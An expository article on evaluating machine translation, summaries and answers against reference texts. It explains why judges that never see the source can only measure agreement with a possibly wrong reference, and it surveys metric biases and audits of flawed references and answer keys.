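# Evaluators that judge from references without observing the ground truth

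## What a judge can and cannot learn from a reference

Reference-based evaluation means grading text by comparing it with an answer that someone has already accepted as good. Developers of translation software have relied on it for decades because bilingual readers need a lot of time to check thousands of translations against their originals, while a program can compare two English sentences in a moment. Researchers grade summaries and answers to factual questions in much the same way, and language models do a growing share of the grading.

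Reference-based evaluation has four parts. The source is the material an output must be true to, such as a Spanish sentence, a news article or a medical record. The reference is a secondhand substitute for the source, for example one translator's English version of the sentence, one editor's summary of the article, or an answer key. The candidate is the output being judged. The judge is whatever scores the candidate, whether a person, a formula or a language model. A judge that automatically returns a number is called a metric. Often the judge does not see the source, so it has to rely on the candidate's agreement with the reference as evidence that the candidate is true to the source.

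A hospital note contains the line "El paciente no toma aspirina desde marzo", and a translator has supplied the reference "The patient has not taken aspirin since March". One translation system produces "The patient has been off aspirin since March", which is correct. Another produces "The patient has taken aspirin since March", which is dangerously wrong. Anyone who reads Spanish can grade the two immediately. A judge with only the reference can grade them too, because this reference is accurate and a careful reader of English can tell that "off aspirin" means the same as "has not taken aspirin". The comparison needs care because the wrong translation omits only the word "not" from the reference, so a count of shared words ranks it above the correct one.

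### What reaches the judge

A source-free judge receives the candidate and a reference but not the source. A reference-free judge receives the candidate without a reference, usually together with the source; translation researchers call this quality estimation. A hybrid judge receives all three texts. Adequacy is the degree to which a translation preserves the meaning of its source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that because adequacy is a relation between those two texts, a score computed without the source measures only agreement between two sentences in the target language. A defender of references can reply that a good human translation carries nearly all of the source's meaning, but the strength of that reply depends on the quality of the particular translation.

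Summarisation and question answering have the same three kinds of judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a language model check news summaries against a human-written reference summary, against the original article, and against both. They did the same for question answering, with a reference answer as the reference and a passage of supporting knowledge as the source. The question does not count as a source because it doesn't establish what is true.

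| Kind of judge | Translation | Summarisation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-free | BLEU compares the candidate with a human translation | A language model compares the summary with a reference summary | A language model compares the answer with an answer key |
| Reference-free | COMETKiwi compares the candidate with the original sentence | A language model compares the summary with the article | A language model compares the answer with a supporting passage |
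| Hybrid | COMET-22 takes the original, the candidate and a human translation | A language model receives the article and a reference summary | A language model receives the passage and the answer key |

The source-free version is the usual one in question answering. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as v = LLM(q, r, c), where a language model takes the question q, the reference answer r and the candidate c, and returns a verdict v. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, instructs the model to accept a candidate only if its final answer is "semantically equivalent to the REFERENCE with respect to the QUESTION", and adds, "Do not rely on external knowledge." Under such instructions, an answer counts as correct if it matches the reference, even when the reference is wrong.

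These labels describe what a judge receives, which can differ greatly from what it uses. Gain and colleagues found that scores from COMET, a hybrid metric, fell about ten times as far when they swapped the reference as when they swapped the source. WMT (2026), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, now tests all these kinds of judge together, with the source always available and a reference optional.

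### Three families of judge

The oldest family of metrics counts shared words. BLEU, which dates from 2002, takes runs of one to four words in the candidate, calculates for each length what share also occurs in the reference, combines the four shares, and penalises a candidate that is too short. chrF counts short strings of characters in a similar way, which makes it more forgiving of different word endings. ROUGE, used in summarisation, mostly measures how much of the reference reappears in the candidate. These metrics don't use the source and need little computation, and anyone can recompute them by hand. They don't account for meaning, so "off" and "not taken" count as different strings. They are still far from obsolete. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) ran BLEU and chrF alongside 2025's language models,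 and chrF did surprisingly well.

Learned metrics replace the words with numbers that a neural network has derived from large amounts of text. BERTScore turns each word into a vector that depends on its context, pairs each word in the candidate with similar words in the reference, and computes a score from how close the pairs are. "Off" can then earn some credit against "not taken". COMET-22 takes vectors for the source, the candidate and the reference, and is trained to predict from them the quality scores that human raters gave in earlier WMT rounds. COMETKiwi is the reference-free version, with the same training data. A metric of this type learns whatever helps to predict those ratings, so it may not learn to check the candidate against the source if similarity to the reference predicts them nearly as well.

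The newest family consists of general language models that follow a written instruction to grade. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) gives the usual reason for introducing them, which is that BLEU and ROUGE work poorly on open-ended tasks, where good answers can differ widely. A language-model judge can return a bare score, a yes or no, or a list of errors. GEMBA-MQM, for instance, prompts GPT-4 to read a source and a candidate, mark each faulty stretch of text, and state how serious it is. These judges can recognise that two differently worded sentences agree, as the aspirin example requires. They can also draw on facts learned in training, which the other families largely lack, and this makes it harder to establish what information their judgments are based on.

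### How researchers test a judge

Meta-evaluation is the procedure for deciding which of these judges to trust. Researchers fix a set of translation systems and a set of texts, collect human ratings of the outputs, run the metric on the same outputs, and measure how closely the two sets of scores agree. The WMT exercise is the most influential meta-evaluation. Other researchers use its results to choose metrics, and those metrics then shape the next translation systems. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) point out in *Mind Which Bird You Favour* that any bias in the test therefore affects both the choice of metrics and the systems built with them.

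The standard method for human evaluation is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Trained annotators compare the translation with the source, mark every error, and assign each a category and a severity. WMT defines a minor error as an imperfection that leaves the core message intact, such as awkward phrasing, and a major error as one that confuses the meaning or misrepresents the source. A minor error usually loses one point and a major error five. The wrong aspirin sentence would therefore lose five points and the correct one none, however many words either shares with the reference. *IndicQE-APE* (2026) notes that WMT uses this laborious method because crowd workers' ratings had ranked translation systems differently from experts' ratings. In a simpler protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark errors without categorizing them, then score the translation on a slider from 0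 to 100. WMT used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs in 2025.

A metric can agree with these ratings at the system level or the segment level. System-level agreement means that the metric identifies the better of two translation systems overall. WMT currently measures this with soft pairwise accuracy. For every pair of systems, this measure estimates from the human scores how confident one can be that the first system beats the second, makes the same estimate from the metric's scores, and takes the gap between the two. If the human scores support a confidence of 0.95 and the metric's scores only 0.65, the gap is 0.30. The final figure is one minus the average gap. Segment-level agreement is how often the metric and the raters put two translations of the same sentence or passage in the same order.

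A metric can rank systems correctly and still judge individual passages badly. Suppose raters prefer system A's translation on 60 of 100 passages and system B's on the other 40. A metric that also scores A higher on 60 passages ranks the systems correctly. But if its choices on individual passages were unrelated to the raters', they would agree on only about 52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), hardly better than a coin toss. Something similar happened in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4.1, working without references, had the highest system-level score of any entrant (0.849) but ranked 18th at segment level (0.489). chrF ranked 4th at system level (0.789) and 2nd at segment level (0.554). Lavie and colleagues mention the unusually difficult, paragraph-length texts as a possible cause but don't settle on an explanation.

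As a check on the test itself, the organisers of that round included a metric that receives only the candidate, without the source or a reference. It scored 0.494 at segment level, slightly above GPT-4.1. Such a metric can detect clumsy English, and perhaps the habits of weak translation systems, but it cannot detect that a fluent sentence about aspirin is missing a "not". So a judge can reach respectable agreement with human raters without checking the candidate against the source or a reference, and a correlation alone is weak evidence that the judge catches false statements.

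The human ratings have faults as well. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a human annotator put pairs of translations in the same order as the MQM scores 75.3% of the time, against 60.7% for GEMBA-MQM, so a metric that reached 75% would already be doing about as well as a person. *IndicQE-APE* compares two human protocols on 2,327 English–Hindi segments and finds a correlation of only 0.57 between them. Shayegh and Kazemi raise a less obvious problem. An MQM total adds together adequacy errors, where the meaning is off, and fluency errors, where the language is. Which of the two dominates the human ranking depends on which varies more among the systems that happen to be in the test. They measure this with a ratio,

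β = (variance of adequacy scores) ÷ (variance of adequacy scores + variance of fluency scores),

with each variance taken across systems. If adequacy has a variance of 9 and fluency a variance of 1, β is 0.9, and metrics sensitive to meaning will come out on top. Reverse the numbers and the prize goes to metrics sensitive to style. Only the adequacy half concerns truth to the source, so a high place in a test with a low β says little about whether a judge would stop the wrong aspirin sentence.

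### Two ways to fail

A judge that doesn't see the source can at best establish whether a candidate agrees with the reference. A candidate can agree with the reference but be unfaithful to the source, or be faithful to the source but disagree with the reference.

| | Candidate true to the source | Candidate false to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Judge finds agreement with the reference | Correct acceptance | **False acceptance** |
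| Judge finds disagreement with the reference | **False rejection** | Correct rejection |

A judge makes a false rejection when it marks a correct candidate wrong or scores it too low, and a false acceptance when it passes a wrong candidate or scores it too high. In the aspirin example, a word-overlap metric makes both errors, because it marks the correct sentence down for "been off" and gives the wrong one nearly full marks.

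Those two mistakes come from a poor comparison, and a better judge would avoid them. Other mistakes come from errors in the reference. If the Spanish note had read "desde mayo" (since May) and the translator had misread the month, the reference would still have "since March". By following the reference, even a judge that compared the English sentences perfectly would reject a correct candidate with "since May" and accept "The patient has been off aspirin since March", which would be wrong.

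### The limit on what a judge can tell apart

The minimum damage this does can be calculated from how often it happens. Suppose a hospital's files contain 100 notes for which the judge receives the same two English sentences: the reference "The patient has not taken aspirin since March" and the candidate "The patient has been off aspirin since March". In 80 of the notes, the Spanish has "marzo". In the other 20 it has "mayo", and both the translator and the translation system wrote "March" by mistake. The candidate is therefore correct 80 times and wrong 20 times, but the judge has no way to tell which notes are which.

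The judge can accept all 100, which produces 20 false acceptances, or reject all 100, which produces 80 false rejections. It could also vary its verdict at random. Let q be the share of correct cases and a the probability that the judge accepts. It then errs on a wrong case with probability a and on a correct case with probability 1 − a, so its overall error rate is

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q.

This expression is linear in a, so its minimum is at one end: 1 − q if the judge always accepts, or q if it always rejects. No policy does better than min(q, 1 − q). Accepting at random 80% of the time, to match the odds, produces 16 false acceptances and 16 false rejections, a total of 32 errors compared with 20 from always accepting.

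Statisticians know this floor as the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach with the inputs it has. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, give the general formula for two classes. With x for everything the classifier receives, it is

β = E[min{P(correct | x), P(wrong | x)}].

(This β is unrelated to the balance ratio above.) To apply it to a judge, we sort the cases into groups that look alike to the judge, take the smaller of the correct and wrong shares in each group, and average these shares, weighted by group size. The floor is zero only if every group is all correct or all wrong.

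Kumar and colleagues reach the same conclusion by asking when a reduced view of the source is good enough. They answer that any two sources with the same reduced view must deserve the same verdict on every possible output. The reference in the hospital files fails this test because it reduces a "marzo" note and a "mayo" note to the same English sentence, though the two notes call for opposite verdicts on the candidate. Later processing cannot recover the lost distinction, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. Using a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning on the same two sentences therefore leaves the same 20 errors.

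A different input can lower the minimum error. A judge that sees the Spanish can separate the 100 notes into 80 that are all correct and 20 that are all wrong, so the minimum drops to zero. In principle, an extra input never raises the minimum, because a judge could always ignore it. In practice, though, Kumar and colleagues found that a language model checked news summaries less accurately when it was given a correct reference summary along with the article.

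The floor also counts false acceptances and false rejections as equally bad, but a hospital would not. If one false acceptance does five times the harm of one false rejection, accepting all 100 notes does 100 units of harm and rejecting them all does 80. The sensible policy is then to reject every note, including the 80 good translations. A judge that returns a score has a similar problem. It can give every note a calibrated score of 0.8, but that does not identify the 20 that need correcting. This may not matter for ranking two translation systems, provided such cases affect both equally, but an average does not help the patient whose note may be wrong.

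### What the judge already knows

The x in the formula stands for all the information a judge has, which for a language model includes what it remembers as well as its prompt. Suppose the task is now question answering, and on 100 questions the candidate matches the answer key. The key is right on 80 of them and out of date on 20. A program that only compares strings has to treat all 100 alike, so it errs on at least 20. A language model may remember some of the answers. Suppose its memory casts doubt on 30 of the matches, including 18 of the 20 wrong ones. If it rejects those 30 and accepts the rest, it makes 12 false rejections and 2 false acceptances, so its knowledge lowers the minimum number of errors from 20 to 14.

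The gain depends entirely on the memory being good. If the same 30 doubts fell at random, the judge would doubt 24 correct answers and miss 14 wrong ones, for a total of 38 errors, nearly twice as many as the string comparison makes. Kumar and colleagues call this second channel "partial and unreliable", and one of their results suggests how it can backfire. They had a language model check answers without the supporting passage. It wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers when it received the answer alone, and 54% when it also received the question. They suspect that the question led the model to recall its own belief about the answer and use it as a private reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is a conjecture, but it fits a result from Lee and colleagues. When they supplied references that contradicted a model's training, judges often rejected candidates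 that plainly matched the reference.

An instruction to ignore outside knowledge, like the one in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. This makes the floor hard to work out for any particular language-model judge. A model may be able to distinguish two questions that otherwise look alike if it remembers the answer to one of them, and a verdict of "incorrect" doesn't show whether the model compared the answer with the reference or relied on memory.

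## How references come to be incomplete or wrong

In the hospital files, 20 notes were wrong because a translator misread a month, but many references are incomplete or wrong without anyone misreading anything. The writer of a reference has to choose one wording, settle points that the source leaves open and decide which details to keep. Some writers also add background that the source doesn't contain. The reference then stays the same for years, while facts change and the systems under test improve.

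### One answer where the source allows several

The Spanish aspirin sentence has several good English translations, and a reference gives only one of them. Collecting more references helps a little. *References Matter* (2025) describes SummEval, a dataset for testing summary metrics, which added ten crowd-written summaries to the existing one for each of 100 news articles. Eleven summaries still cover only a small part of the acceptable answers.

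A harder problem arises when the source itself has two possible meanings. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," where the proposal could be Ravi's or Mohan's. A translator may keep the ambiguity, or may make the proposal clearly Mohan's, out of preference or because the grammar of the target language requires a choice. If the reference makes the proposal Mohan's, a source-free judge will penalise a candidate that keeps the ambiguity or makes the proposal Ravi's, although neither contradicts the source. It will pass a candidate that makes the proposal Mohan's, although the source supports that reading no better. Gain and colleagues hold that a faithful translation should keep an ambiguity whenever the target language can do so naturally. By that standard, the reference may be the faulty translation, and the judge will penalise the candidate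 that correctly kept the ambiguity.

Sometimes the target language has no neutral option. "The doctor has arrived" doesn't give the doctor's sex, but the usual Spanish translations do, with "el médico" for a man and "la médica" for a woman. If nothing else in the document indicates the doctor's sex, both are acceptable, and the reference contains whichever the translator picked. If an earlier paragraph calls the doctor "she", only "la médica" is right, and the reference gives useful information to a judge that sees only the one sentence. But that judge can't tell whether the gendered word is based on the document or was an arbitrary choice.

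Answer keys have the same weakness when a question is underspecified. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six sets of questions that developers use to test language models. One question, from a benchmark called CritPt, asks for the lowest energy of a lattice of interacting spins, with the strength of every interaction set to 1, but doesn't specify whether that 1 multiplies Pauli operators or spin operators, which are half as large. Each interaction involves two operators, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. A key with a single number is correct under only one convention, so a solver who uses the other can do all the physics correctly and still fail. The reviewers repaired the question by writing out the formula in full.

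### What writers leave out and what they add

A reference summary always leaves out part of its source, and how much depends on the instructions for writing it. According to *References Matter*, DUC2004, a set of 489 news documents that played a large part in summarisation research, has references of at most 75 characters. The English aspirin sentence is 45 characters long. A 75-character reference can confirm one or two facts and provides no evidence about the rest of the article.

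Longer references have gaps too. The popular CNN/DailyMail dataset takes its references from the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites publish with their articles. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak et al., 2023) reproduces one about a luxury handbag. It mentions that the bag is exclusive, that experts consider it a good investment, and that Kim Kardashian and Victoria Beckham like the brand, but it omits the £140,000 price and the rubies. A judge with only this reference can't check whether a candidate summary gives the right price.

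Additions are harder to notice. XSum, a dataset of BBC news, uses the bold opening of each article as the reference and the rest as the source. Journalists write the opening to introduce the story and needn't repeat every fact from it later, so the reference can contain a name, an age or a place that the source lacks.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez and colleagues studied XSum and reported that more than 70% of single-sentence summaries distorted the article or added something to it. Most of the faults were additions, and over 90% of the additions were false. Zhang and colleagues later measured the references directly. They sampled 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and had three crowd workers judge whether each summary was faithful to its article. On a scale where 1 means that every rater accepted every summary, the references averaged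 0.84 on CNN/DailyMail and only 0.37 on XSum. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 scored 0.99 and 0.97, respectively.

*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) reports that the human references in another news dataset, XL-Sum, were less consistent with their articles than the models' summaries were, partly because the writers added general knowledge and their own interpretation. People value such additions in a human summary, but they would count as hallucinations in a model's. A second, higher-quality set of human summaries was significantly more accurate, so the low scores have more to do with how a dataset's builders obtain their references than with human writing as such.

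### An audit of clinical notes

Omissions and additions matter more in medicine, where developers often score AI-written notes against notes by clinicians. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked clinicians' notes against what the doctor and patient had said. The notes came from two public collections of simulated consultations, PriMock57 (British primary care) and ACI-Bench (American clinics). A language model instructed not to penalise valid paraphrase compared each note with its transcript and listed every discrepancy. It labelled a discrepancy material if the discrepancy could change someone's understanding of the patient or the patient's care.

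All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

| Material discrepancies | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from the note | 310 | 185 |
| Fact wrong in the note | 139 | 57 |
| Claim without support in the transcript | 60 | 42 |
| Doubt turned into certainty | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |

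The last kind resembles the translator's decision about Ravi and Mohan. In one consultation the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a contusion as a definite diagnosis.

Fox and colleagues give several caveats. The auditor was a single model with a strict rubric, so they put less weight on the 100% figure than on the number and severity of the discrepancies. The PriMock57 notes are terse by design, which inflates the count of missing facts. The standard is also stricter than ordinary clinical practice, since a good short note can leave out much of what the patient mentioned. The researchers also build evaluation tools commercially.

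Brevity can't explain the whole result. Even excluding missing facts, the table contains 256 material discrepancies for PriMock57 and 135 for ACI-Bench, or about five and three per note. Some of these may be false alarms. Fox and colleagues tested the same system on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of 650 known facts. But that test measures whether the model finds what is in a transcript, and a model could pass it while exaggerating the faults in a note.

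### Mistakes in human translations

For translation, people rather than a model have audited the references. WMT's annotators mark errors in the human reference as well as in the machine translations, so the reference receives an MQM score and a rank like any other system. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected these annotations from the 2022 to 2024 campaigns and discarded the errors that WMT's organisers had planted to test the annotators' attention, leaving the mistakes that translators had made.

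| Year | Language pair | Rank of the human reference | Segments with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German (two references) | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% and 35.6% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
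| 2024 | English–German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% and 47.6% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

The shares in the last column, which range from 19% to 87%, are a poor guide to which references are worse. The English–Chinese reference of 2022 had errors in 86% of its segments but ranked above every machine, while the English–Spanish reference of 2024 had the smallest share of faulty segments and ranked eighth. Some annotators mark more errors than others, and in the English–Chinese case three of them checked every segment. Kim and colleagues note that annotators also marked the most errors in machine output in the two test sets with the highest shares.

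The ranks are more informative because they compare translations within a single campaign. A human reference came first in five of the six test sets from 2022 and 2023 and in none of the three from 2024. The 2024 margins were small, though. The best system beat the better reference by 0.43 MQM points per segment for English–Spanish, 0.27 for English–German and 0.13 for Japanese–Chinese, where a minor error counts for one point. The ranks changed because machine translation had caught up with human translators, not because the humans had become careless. A reference that was once clearly better than the translations under test was now one of several good ones.

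Many of the marked errors would do a judge little harm. Typing and punctuation slips were the most frequent kind that Kim and colleagues tracked, at about 143 per thousand segments, and only about 1% of them were major. Additions that the source doesn't support were much rarer, at about 22 per thousand, but half were major. Untranslated fragments were about as common as additions, and a quarter were major.

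A wrong name in a reference leaves the sentence fluent. Only three of the campaigns counted wrong names separately, and in those they made up 2.6%, 7.4% and 14.7% of the reference errors. A segment with a wrong name usually had only one. In tests with deliberately corrupted references, Kim and colleagues found that wrong names were the hardest kind of error for metrics to detect.

They also tried to estimate the number of wrong names in the other test sets with simple rules, such as looking for a capitalised word in the text an annotator had marked. When they calibrated the rules on two of the three labelled language pairs and applied them to Hebrew–English, they estimated that its reference had no wrong names, although the annotators had found 55. Even with the error already located, a program using surface clues could not reliably tell what kind of error it was.

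### Answer keys that strong models have corrected

Answer keys can be wrong even for well-posed calculations, which, unlike translations, have only one right result. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 unpublished research problems with known solutions, supplied by specialists in theoretical physics. The problems are numerical wherever possible, so that grading doesn't depend on a language model's opinion of whether two formulas are equivalent. Several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the key. When the specialists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

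Two other questions left a convention unstated, as the CritPt question did. For these, Chandra and colleagues widened the answer key to accept each convention the models had used.

Ansari and colleagues had reviewers examine 308 apparent errors by language models across the six physics benchmarks. The reviewers attributed 194 to the benchmark, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model. The 194 include ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as well as wrong answer keys, and the published totals don't separate them.

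On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so these numbers give only a minimum for the share of all questions that are faulty. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, at least 86 of 202 questions (43%) had a fault. The minimum was 26 of 100 for PRISM-Physics, 18 of 100 for UGPhysics and 13 of 100 for PHYBench. For a sixth benchmark, on condensed matter theory, the reviewers checked all 50 questions and found faults in 30. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam likely to be wrong.

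Checking where a strong model disagrees with the answer key is an efficient way to find wrong keys, but it finds only some of them. If the model makes the same mistake as the key, its answer is marked correct and nobody has a reason to look again. Reviewing only the answers marked wrong can also raise the model's score but never lower it. The specialists made the corrections in *TheoPhysEval* themselves, so these limits don't cast doubt on them, but the remaining keys have had a weaker check.

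### Answers that go out of date

A reference can be correct when someone writes it but wrong by the time a judge uses it. For example, an answer key that names a country's prime minister becomes wrong when someone else takes office.

*Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) gives a rough measure of how quickly references can become outdated, although it covers draft summaries rather than references. The drafts were based on an early version of a changing body of text. A language model compared them with the updated version and found an average of 1.97 outdated claims per draft. An editing method designed to repair the drafts reduced that to 1.36. A reference summary based on the same early version would presumably become outdated in the same way, and benchmark builders don't usually update theirs.

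### References written by machines

Good references take a lot of work. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025), finance professionals needed about an hour to write, clean and verify each question and its answer. Many developers have a language model write the references instead.

MT-Bench, a well-known set of conversational questions, uses GPT-4's answers as references for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 answers and found 15 (37.5%) incorrect or inconsistent. By "inconsistent" they mean that the final answer is right but the reasoning is invalid, so the share of wrong final answers may be lower. GPT-4 is an old model, and the physics results suggest that a current one would make far fewer such mistakes.

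Even with better models, choosing among their outputs remains a problem. WMT's 2026 campaign had ten language pairs without any human reference. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) describe how they made substitute references for these and six other pairs. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under up to five different prompts, producing up to 26 candidates per document. Three reference-free metrics, MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL, scored every candidate against the original document. A selection program picked the best one, and GPT-5.5 edited the result.

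The first version of the selection program ranked the candidates by MetricX and CometKiwi and took the one with the best average rank. A language identifier flagged 154 of its 3,277 choices as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms, where the identifier mistook Indonesian for Malay. The other 145 were real errors, and most were fluent text in a larger neighbouring language. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. None of the three metrics detected the failure, and several of the wrong-language texts scored best among the candidates for their document.

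Two obvious remedies fell short. Favouring candidates that resembled the other leading candidates reduced the number of flagged documents only to 87, because several models had made the same mistake and so their candidates resembled each other. Editing by GPT-5.5 worked better, but only after the team rewrote its instructions to name the target language and the language most likely to replace it. Even then, GPT-5.5 changed more than 98% of the documents, although fewer than 5% had the fault it was meant to fix.

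The team solved the problem by changing the selection score. For each candidate c, the score is

F(c) = Σ wₘ zₘ(c),

where zₘ(c) is the number of standard deviations by which the candidate beats the average for its document on metric m, and wₘ is the weight of that metric. If the language identifier detects the wrong language with confidence p, the program subtracts 3p. A Russian candidate that is 1.2 standard deviations above average, identified with 95% confidence, drops to 1.2 − 2.85 = −1.65, well below a Kazakh candidate of average quality. The final version gives all the weight to MetricX, which had agreed best with human ratings in the previous year's data. It selected no wrong-language documents, and GPT-5.5's edits replaced just 29 of its choices. The penalty has a cost for Indonesian, where it sometimes counts against correct translations.

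Human ratings arrived after the references were complete. On the 100-point ESA scale, references the program had kept from a frontier model scored within two points of the strongest systems, while those from a smaller open model specialised in translation scored 14 to 17 points below them. The metrics were weak guides to such choices, since on the previous year's data each agreed with human raters about which of two translations was better only 56 to 58% of the time.

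The machine-made references were nevertheless about as good as human ones for ranking whole systems. Kanojia and colleagues used chrF to score 30 systems against each kind of reference on 1,363 segments that had both. The resulting rankings had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.83 for the machine-made references and 0.82 for the human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. On the full set of machine-made references, GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score but came only eighth with human raters. It had written 23% of those references itself, which may have inflated its score.

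## How correct answers lose marks for different wording

A correct candidate can lose marks even when the reference is accurate. "The patient has not taken aspirin since March" and "The patient has been off aspirin since March" are both good translations of the hospital note, but a judge that counts shared words treats every difference in wording from the reference as a loss of quality.

### Counting single words

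The simplest version of the count uses precision, the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate. F1 is their harmonic mean, which here equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two sentences.

The correct candidate and the reference have eight words each and share six: "the", "patient", "has", "aspirin", "since" and "March". Precision and recall are both 6/8, so F1 is 0.75. The wrong candidate, "The patient has taken aspirin since March", has seven words, and all of them occur in the reference. Its precision is 7/7, its recall is 7/8, and its F1 is 0.93.

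The count gives every word the same weight, so dropping "not" lowers the score no more than dropping "the", and less than the two harmless replacements in the correct candidate do.

### Why longer sequences widen the penalty

BLEU also checks whether the words occur in the same order, by counting runs of one to four words. Its formula is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of the candidate's runs of n words that also occur in the reference. A repeated run earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. BP is the brevity penalty. For a candidate of length c and a reference of length r, it is 1 if c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) if the candidate is shorter.

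| | Correct: "has been off aspirin" | Wrong: "has taken aspirin" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words (p₁) | 6/8 | 7/7 |
| Runs of two (p₂) | 4/7 | 5/6 |
| Runs of three (p₃) | 2/6 | 3/5 |
| Runs of four (p₄) | 0/5 | 1/4 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.87 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.52 |

When two neighbouring words in the middle of a sentence are replaced, the n + 1 runs of n words that include either new word no longer match the reference. Deleting one word affects only the n − 1 runs that span the gap. With runs of four words, none of the paraphrase's five runs match, while the sentence without "not" still matches on "taken aspirin since March".

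A single zero makes the whole product zero. BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where some four-word run nearly always matches. Programs that apply it to single sentences avoid the zero by smoothing. One common method counts the first missing match as half a match, which raises p₄ to 0.1 and the correct candidate's score to 0.35. The wrong candidate then scores 49% higher than the correct one, compared with 24% higher under F1.

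Correct answers lose more marks when they are reworded more thoroughly. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the reference "This did not bother anybody" and the candidate "Nobody was bothered by this". The candidate is a good translation, but apart from the full stop it shares only the word "this" with the reference. The paper also cites an estimate that a single sentence may have billions of valid translations.

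### A bias towards literal translation

BLEU can misrank translation systems because rewording is likely to lower some systems' scores more than others. Human translators tend to keep the sentence structure of the original, a style that researchers call translationese, so a system that translates phrase by phrase is likely to share more runs of words with the reference than a system that writes more natural German.

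Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested this by changing the references but not BLEU. They asked linguists to rewrite the references for WMT's 2019 English–German test as much as possible without changing the meaning. They then scored the 22 competing systems against each set of references and compared the resulting rankings with human ratings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of systems ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. τ rose from 0.72 with the original references to 0.79 with the rewritten ones, and from 0.75 to 0.91 on the 2018 test.

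The change was clearest among the best systems. Human raters had ranked Facebook's system first. Among the top seven, its BLEU score ranked sixth against the original references (43.6, when the highest was 46.0) but first against the rewritten ones (15.1).

All seven systems scored between 13 and 16 against the rewritten references, so individual translations lost far more marks than before, even though the ranking improved. Freitag and colleagues found that the four-item run Facebook's system matched most often in the original references was the German for ", he said." (BLEU counts punctuation marks as words), with 28 matches. Against the rewritten ones, the most frequent matches were "Wheeling, West Virginia", the name Christine Blasey Ford and an earthquake's magnitude. Stock phrases no longer earned credit, and much of what still matched was content that any good translation has to include.

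Raters scored the rewritten references lower for accuracy than the originals, at 81.8 out of 100 compared with 85.3, although the researchers suspect that unfamiliar sentence structures are harder to rate. The rewritten references were useful because they had less of the literal style that some systems share with human translators.

### Tuning a system on the wrong references

A biased score also affects the systems that developers build with it. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, rebuilt the winning English–German system of 2019 in two versions. They chose the design of one version to get the best BLEU score against ordinary references, and the design of the other to get the best score against rewritten references. They made all the choices on 2018 data and compared the versions on the 2019 test.

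| | Tuned on ordinary references | Tuned on rewritten references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ordinary references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, rewritten references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human quality rating (0 to 6) | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

Linguists rated the quality of two translations of 1,000 sentences, with the English source shown next to both. Another group compared fluency without seeing the source. Both groups clearly preferred the version that scored 5.2 BLEU points lower, a gap that would normally lead a developer to discard it.

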